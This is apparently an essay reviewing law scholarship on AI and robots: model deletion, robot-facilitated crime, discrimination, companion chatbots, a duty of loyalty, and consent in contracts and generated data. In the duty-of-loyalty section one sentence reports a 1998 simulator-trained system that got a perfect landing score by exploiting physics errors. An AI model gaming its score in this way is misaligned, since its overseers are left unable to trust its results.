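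Lee argues that regulators now use one name for two remedies that both involve deleting a model. If a company trained a model on unlawful data, deletion takes away what the company gained by breaking the law. If a model hurts people when someone uses it, deletion works more like a product recall and should not depend on whether the maker did anything wrong.

The FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid shows how the two get confused. The agency accused Rite Aid of unfairly using a facial recognition system obtained from another company. The order covered models derived from data Rite Aid had collected or used with the system. As Lee points out, those models may not include the one Rite Aid had been using.

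Lee's other main objection to deletion is that many companies may build products on one general-purpose model, so deleting it could punish firms that did nothing wrong while hardly affecting the firm at fault. Recalls are more flexible because a regulator can start with a warning label or a small repair and go on to stopping production and ordering refunds. Lee would keep deletion for egregious offences or very large potential harms.

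In her review for Jotwell, Kaminski compares Lee's paper with one by Daniel Wilf-Townsend, who objects that the FTC has in effect followed a "no bad bytes" rule, under which even a little unlawful data can lead to the deletion of a whole model. He would ask how much of the model's value comes from that data. Kaminski replies that courts would then have to put a value on data, and that avoiding this was one of the main attractions of deletion. Her reply is strong for large language models, where it would be very hard to determine what one person's photos or messages contributed. But Wilf-Townsend can still rely on other factors, such as how culpable the company was and whether filtering the model's output would be enough.

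Kaminski also thinks both authors understate the politics. In 2021 the Supreme Court took away one of the FTC's ways of recovering money from companies. The agency's use of deletion sped up in this context, perhaps to replace what it had lost. But deletion is a poor replacement for victims, because it stops future harm without compensating them.

### Crimes committed with robots

If someone deliberately harms people with a robot, the state can prosecute. In *Robot-Facilitated Crime*, Panattoni (2025) agrees with most scholars that a robot cannot be a criminal, because guilt requires moral understanding. That leaves open whether a person who commits a crime with a robot deserves a harsher sentence.

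An Italian government bill of May 2024 proposed an aggravating circumstance, and so a harsher sentence, for any crime in which AI served as a "deceptive means", hindered the victim's or the state's defence, or made the consequences worse. Crimes such as fraud, money laundering and copyright infringement would have carried higher penalties if the offender used AI. The bill would also have created an offence for sexual deepfakes, which are fake sexual images or videos of real people.

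Panattoni objects that the general rule is so broad that judges could raise a sentence whenever AI was involved, even if the AI added little to the harm. She also doubts that new rules are always necessary, since some countries already punish drug trafficking more severely when it involves an aircraft, with or without a pilot. She would raise penalties only for particular crimes, once there is evidence that robots make them much worse.

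She thinks the best candidates are killings and injuries, because a robot can hurt several people at once and from a distance. She adds that such crimes would damage public trust in robots. This second reason is weaker, because it would justify a longer sentence even where the victim suffered no more than in an ordinary attack. By her own standard, it is also too early to decide, since she acknowledges there are hardly any real cases.

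Panattoni's other proposal is to make it a crime to turn an ordinary robot into a weapon. Her discussant, Elizabeth Joh, wondered whether transforming a robot into a criminal should be punished, which reminded Grossman in net.wars of old debates about hacking. Panattoni takes computer crime as a model, since many countries punish people for distributing malware before anyone has used it to do damage. She also cautions that the computer fraud laws of the 1990s did not stop computer crime.

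Italy enacted its AI law in September 2025 as Law 132. Parliament kept the general aggravating circumstance that Panattoni had criticised, and made it a crime to spread harmful deepfakes of people without their consent.

### Discrimination as an injury

At Windsor, Andrew Selbst of UCLA objected to this kind of lawmaking, saying that "a law focusing on specific harms impedes a structural view." Grossman quotes him in her account of the debate on whether to adjust criminal justice at the edges or question it fundamentally. His remark applies to civil claims as well, because the baker's customer could win her case without changing how anyone else's agent buys food.

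Selbst's own paper at the meeting, with Carys Craig as discussant, was about AI and discrimination as an injury. Selbst's earlier *Unfair Artificial Intelligence* looked to the FTC to overcome the limits of discrimination law. The agency can act against a practice that causes substantial injury if people cannot reasonably avoid the injury and the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. The agency does not have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate.

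Banks (2026) argues in the Stanford Law Review Online that AI can reproduce racial disparities even when no one intends it to. Banks therefore wants to strengthen "disparate impact" law, which judges a practice by its unequal effects rather than by the intent behind it. The federal government has moved in the opposite direction, with an executive order in April 2025 and a Justice Department decision that December to rescind parts of its civil rights rules. This leaves more of the enforcement to individuals, who may never learn that they have a claim. A rejected job applicant, for example, rarely sees how a hiring system treated other applicants.

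## Generative AI in relationships, contracts and personal data

Unlike a rejected job applicant, who may not know that an AI system had any part in the decision, a chatbot user knows they are dealing with AI and has clicked "I agree" to its terms. Several papers from Boston and Windsor argue that this agreement protects the user very little and that the law should put duties on the company.

### How a company can make its users vulnerable

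In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the maker of the companion chatbot Replika, to stop collecting Italian users' data. The authority said minors were receiving inappropriate messages on the app. Luka then turned off erotic conversation for everyone, apparently in response. Adults who had formed romantic attachments to their chatbots took the change so badly that Replika posted information about suicide prevention. Two months later the company restored the old behaviour for people who had joined before February.

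The regulator had only children in mind, and Luka's response hurt adults. In *Socio-Digital Vulnerability* (2023), Daniella DiPaola and Ryan Calo blame a legal habit of treating vulnerability as a fixed status. They see vulnerability as a state that anyone can enter, as a man might when he starts drinking after a trauma, and that a company can create by design.

Replika sold clothes and personality traits for its chatbots, and said about a quarter of its users paid for a yearly subscription. DiPaola and Calo imagine a company that goes further by having its chatbot flirt with users, then offering them erotic chat as a paid extra late at night, when they are most susceptible. Users would agree to the purchase, but in a state of mind the company had produced.

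Most laws against this kind of conduct are what the law professor Samuel Bray calls "harm rules", which punish people for doing damage. DiPaola and Calo want more "power rules", which make the victim stronger or the offender weaker before any harm occurs, such as a law requiring late-night shops to fit bulletproof windows. For companions, they suggest letting people pay once upfront instead of subscribing. They would also require companies to keep supporting features that people become attached to, and let users sue if a company wrongfully withdraws them. They also propose labels, but concede in a footnote that people who know how a social machine works still treat it as a social partner.

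The discussant, Judith Donath, had asked in an earlier essay who a robot dog fetches for. The dog may appear to enjoy the game, but its maker decides when it appears to.

The duty of continued support is the riskiest of these proposals. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days after many of them protested. A company that finds its chatbot reinforcing users' delusions needs to be able to change it quickly, however attached the users are. DiPaola and Calo also mention "design for exit", or planning for the end of the relationship, which seems safer to require.

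### A duty of loyalty

Boine (2023), in *Fiduciary Principles in AI*, proposes that companies owe users a fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act loyally in another person's interest that already binds trustees, lawyers and doctors. Under the test she takes from the legal scholar Tamar Frankel, a fiduciary offers a useful service that usually needs expertise, the client has to entrust the fiduciary with property or power, doing so is risky, and checking up on the fiduciary would cost the client too much. Boine thinks AI assistants meet this test because people confide in them and rely on their answers but cannot inspect the model.

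A duty of loyalty would cover conduct that negligence claims usually miss because nobody is injured. Boine borrows an example from Hartzog and Richards, in which the retailer Target used its data to work out which customers were pregnant and sent them coupons that revealed this. When the customers disliked it, Target hid the coupons among irrelevant ones for wine glasses and lawnmower blades. That was legal, but Hartzog and Richards call it clearly disloyal. By the same standard, a company's digital therapist should not recommend that company's paid meditation app.

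Lina Khan and David Pozen make the best-known objection, that a company cannot be loyal to its users when it already has a duty to its shareholders. A less addictive Facebook, for example, would be better for users but less profitable. Boine replies that other scholars have answered this, and that paid subscriptions would ease the conflict because companies would have to please their users to keep them. Replika weakens the case for subscriptions, though. DiPaola and Calo point out that its income depended on emotional connection and long-term engagement, so the company could profit from subscribers who were too attached to leave.

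Boine is more persuasive about the limits of the courts. Disloyalty usually requires intent, and an AI system can work against its user without anyone intending it. In 1998, for example, a system trained to land an aircraft in a simulator learned to get a perfect score by exploiting errors in the simulator's physics. Boine expects judges to look at a system's designed purpose instead of a state of mind, but that approach fits general-purpose systems poorly, as it did in the draft EU Act. She therefore wants regulators involved as well.

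Her main evidence that the idea is workable is a 2020 complaint by Massachusetts regulators accusing the trading app Robinhood of breaching a fiduciary duty. But Robinhood was a licensed broker, so the case is weak evidence about a chatbot that people use for purposes as different as finding recipes and coping with grief. Marks notes in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that a proposal to treat digital platforms as "information fiduciaries" is more than a decade old and never took hold in law, but does not think the fiduciary idea itself was at fault.

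Boine's discussant was Lauren Scholz, who has argued for applying agency law to some of the algorithms that form contracts.

### Borrowing from family law

Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment* cites a survey by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, which found that 72% of American teenagers had used AI chatbots and a third described them as sources of friendship or emotional support. In *AI Companions and Family Law*, Huntington argues that ordinary consumer law is too general for AI companions because people have a relationship with a companion that they don't have with a coding assistant, and attachment makes users vulnerable.

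She takes several lessons from family law:

- The state has an interest in encouraging good relationships and in reducing the harm from abusive or neglectful ones.
- The law often has to intervene when one side has much more power than the other.
- Mental health professionals need expertise and a licence, so chatbots that companies market for therapy should face a similar check.
- The public accepts rules for minors more readily than rules for adults, and states are more likely to act than Congress.

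The analogy is strongest for licensing, since licensing concerns the service and would make sense even if nobody became attached. It is weaker for abuse. Huntington acknowledges that the relationship is not reciprocal, because the user only has the illusion that the chatbot cares, and she relies on how the relationship feels to the user. But family law usually deals with two people who both have interests and responsibilities. A court can order a violent husband to stay away from his wife, but Replika's users were harmed by the separation itself.

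The company that runs a chatbot is a third party in the relationship. Kate Darling, who studies how people respond to robots, told the Windsor meeting that the imbalance of power is worse because users "think they're talking to a chatbot when they're really talking to a company", as net.wars reports. Boine had made a similar point in Boston, citing Snapchat's use of conversations with its chatbot to target advertising. Darling's remark improves Huntington's argument by identifying the company as the party that should owe the duty. It also makes the family comparison less necessary, because consumer law already covers the relationship between a company and a customer.

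Vance Ricks was the discussant. *The Impact of AI Companions on Family Law* (Huntington, 2026) has since raised harder questions, such as whether a therapy bot should have to report a child's account of abuse, and whether poorer children will get only AI teachers and therapists.

### Should adults be free to choose?

The papers contain a good argument for letting adults use AI companions without interference. Replika's users had chosen their companions, and some said the chatbots made them kinder. They were harmed when the company, under pressure from a regulator, took away what they had chosen. New York State gives older people AI companions to relieve loneliness, and Huntington cites positive reports from users, though she describes the evidence on companions as thin. DiPaola and Calo warn that technology companies have reasons to exaggerate how well they can influence people.

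This is a strong case against banning companions for adults, or against having officials decide which conversations adults may have. It is a much weaker case against a duty of loyalty. Choosing an AI girlfriend does not mean choosing one that the company tunes to make leaving painful, and people could still choose an AI girlfriend if such tuning were banned. A user's consent also does not resolve the problem of harm to other people. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) considers damage to users' human relationships and to society.

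### The first companion-chatbot laws

American states began to legislate in 2025.

| State | In force | What it covers | Main duties | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | May 2025 | mental health chatbots | say that the chatbot is AI; do not sell users' health data; label advertising and do not target it using conversations | state |
| Illinois | August 2025 | therapy | no therapy by AI without a licensed professional | state |
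| New York | November 2025 | AI companions | have a protocol for suicidal users; remind users at the start and every three hours that they are not talking to a human | state |
| California | January 2026 | companion chatbots | have a protocol for suicidal users; tell users it is AI if they could be misled; give known minors break reminders and protection from sexual content | injured users |

Illinois comes closest to Huntington's lesson about licensing, and goes further by reserving therapy for human professionals. California's extra rules for minors fit her prediction about what the public will accept. Utah's limits on advertising resemble a small part of Boine's duty of loyalty, because they restrict how a company may profit from what a patient confides.

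The New York and California laws rely heavily on telling people that they are talking to a machine. If DiPaola and Calo's footnote is right, this will do little for someone who is already attached. The suicide protocols are real duties, but they address emergencies and do not regulate the business model. An early version of California's bill would have stopped companies from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. Legislators removed that provision, which was the part closest to a duty of loyalty for companions. None of the four laws addresses a company's abrupt withdrawal of a companion.

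California lets an injured user claim $1,000 per violation without proving a larger loss. Columbia Law School's *Professor Clare Huntington ’96 on AI Companions* also mentions Federal Trade Commission inquiries and lawsuits by parents over the deaths of children.

### Contracts that nobody reads or writes

Huntington shared the 2025 paper award, named after Ian Kerr, with Katie Szilagyi and Marina Pavlović, according to Thomasen and Dunn. Calo, Darling and Hartzog were on the five-member prize committee. The second winning paper is about the "I agree" button.

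Contract law traditionally requires *consensus ad idem*, a meeting of minds. Szilagyi and Pavlović (2025) argue in *Consensus ad artificialis* that standard terms had made this a fiction long before generative AI. Amazon's terms for the Kindle ran to 73,198 words, about nine hours of reading. When a woman died of an allergic reaction after eating at a restaurant in a Disney shopping complex, Disney argued that her husband could not go to court because he had once signed up for a free trial of its streaming service. In New Jersey, a couple injured in an Uber crash could not take their case to court because of terms their daughter had accepted while ordering food.

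Generative AI could in principle make consent more meaningful, since a chatbot can explain in a minute terms that take nine hours to read. Szilagyi and Pavlović accept that this would narrow the gap in information, but consumers still could not change the terms. Competitors' terms are often nearly identical, and most people will choose a lower price today over protection from a remote risk. Worse, courts might start treating consumers as well informed and hold them more strictly to terms they had no power to refuse. This is a prediction, but a plausible one, because a Canadian court has already told a cruise passenger that she could have turned down the contract and not gone on the cruise.

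They may be too pessimistic about the tools. A consumer group could use them to compare contracts across a whole industry and publicise the worst terms, without every customer having to read the contracts. *Generative Contracts* (Williams, 2025) considers how consumers can use generative AI to write their own contracts, though this helps most where the other side is willing to negotiate.

The people who issue contracts may not understand them either. Szilagyi and Pavlović cite research on lawyers who spend about three and a half minutes adapting old clauses whose purpose few of them remember. Szilagyi and Pavlović expect AI to cut this to thirty seconds without improving the clauses. *The New Era of Lawyerless Contracting* (Nenadic, 2026) describes small online sellers and bloggers who draft consumer contracts with templates and AI tools without speaking to a lawyer.

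Martin-Bariteau and Pavlovic (2021) wrote in *AI and Contract Law* that the growing use of AI in contracting did not pose significant challenges to contract law. Pavlović is more worried in her later paper with Szilagyi, most of all about automated enforcement. Disney dropped its argument for arbitration after a public outcry because people at the company could see the damage to its reputation. If a system automatically sent every dispute to arbitration, nobody at the company would have that chance to reconsider, and no judge would first decide whether the clause was fair.

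Courts can still hold companies responsible for what their chatbots say. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after flying. The airline suggested that it was not responsible for the chatbot, a claim the tribunal called "remarkable". The tribunal held Air Canada liable, much as Darling's remark would suggest. But the airline had also tried to rely on its terms and conditions, and the tribunal ignored them only because Air Canada had failed to file them, so a company that did file its terms might have more success.

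Szilagyi and Pavlović's discussant, Pascale Chapdelaine, has studied another limit on consent. Some companies use personal data to charge each customer as much as that person will pay, and the customer agrees to the price without knowing that others see a different one.

In Berlin a year later, Shira Gur-Arieh's *LLMs and the Collapse of Legal Indeterminacy* examined the meaning of legal texts. "Indeterminacy" means that the law often supports more than one defensible answer, which lets a consumer argue for a more favorable reading of a clause. Some scholars want to reduce that room for argument. *Contractual Deepfakes* (2026) cites a proposal by Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman to use language models to answer questions about what contracts mean. If a company drafts a contract with a model and a judge then uses a similar model to interpret it, the consumer could lose before anyone hears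 the other reading.

### People who never agreed to anything

Generative AI also affects people who have never used it. In 2017 detectives published a face that a company had predicted from DNA left at the scene of a 1990 killing. Three years later, one of the detectives asked to run the picture through a facial recognition system. Matsumi (2025) uses the case in *The Concept of Generated Personal Data* to ask whose data the predicted face is.

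Hideyuki Matsumi uses "generated personal data" to mean information about a person that an algorithm produces from other data, including credit scores and pictures. If an algorithm predicts a face from DNA, the DNA's owner has an obvious claim to the picture. But an innocent man who happens to resemble it may become a suspect, though he supplied none of the data. Generative models make it even harder to decide who has a claim, because a model may train on millions of real faces and produce a "virtual person" who looks like someone whose face was not among them.

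Consent cannot solve this, since nobody knows in advance whom the picture will resemble. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, does not rely on consent alone and gives people a right to correct inaccurate data. Matsumi says generated data strains that right, among other things. A person can correct a wrong address, but it is less clear how to correct a prediction about an event that has not happened. Matsumi thinks the law needs to recognize generated data but that this is not sufficient, and looks to rules on how companies may generate it. Sarita Schoenebeck was the discussant.

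Maddalena Castellani proposes a "Right to Freedom from Vocal Identity Confusion" in the title of her Berlin paper on synthetic voices. According to We Robot, Neil Richards was the discussant for her paper and Gur-Arieh's, on a panel about AI's "problem with nuances". American law has protected some voices since *Midler v. Ford* (1988), in which the singer Bette Midler won a claim over an advertisement that used an imitator. That ruling covers distinctive, widely known voices. A right against confusion could help people who are not famous, such as a woman whose voice someone clones to phone her parents and ask for money. Neither she nor her parents have accepted any terms, so the right would have to bind the caller and the company that supplied the cloned voice.
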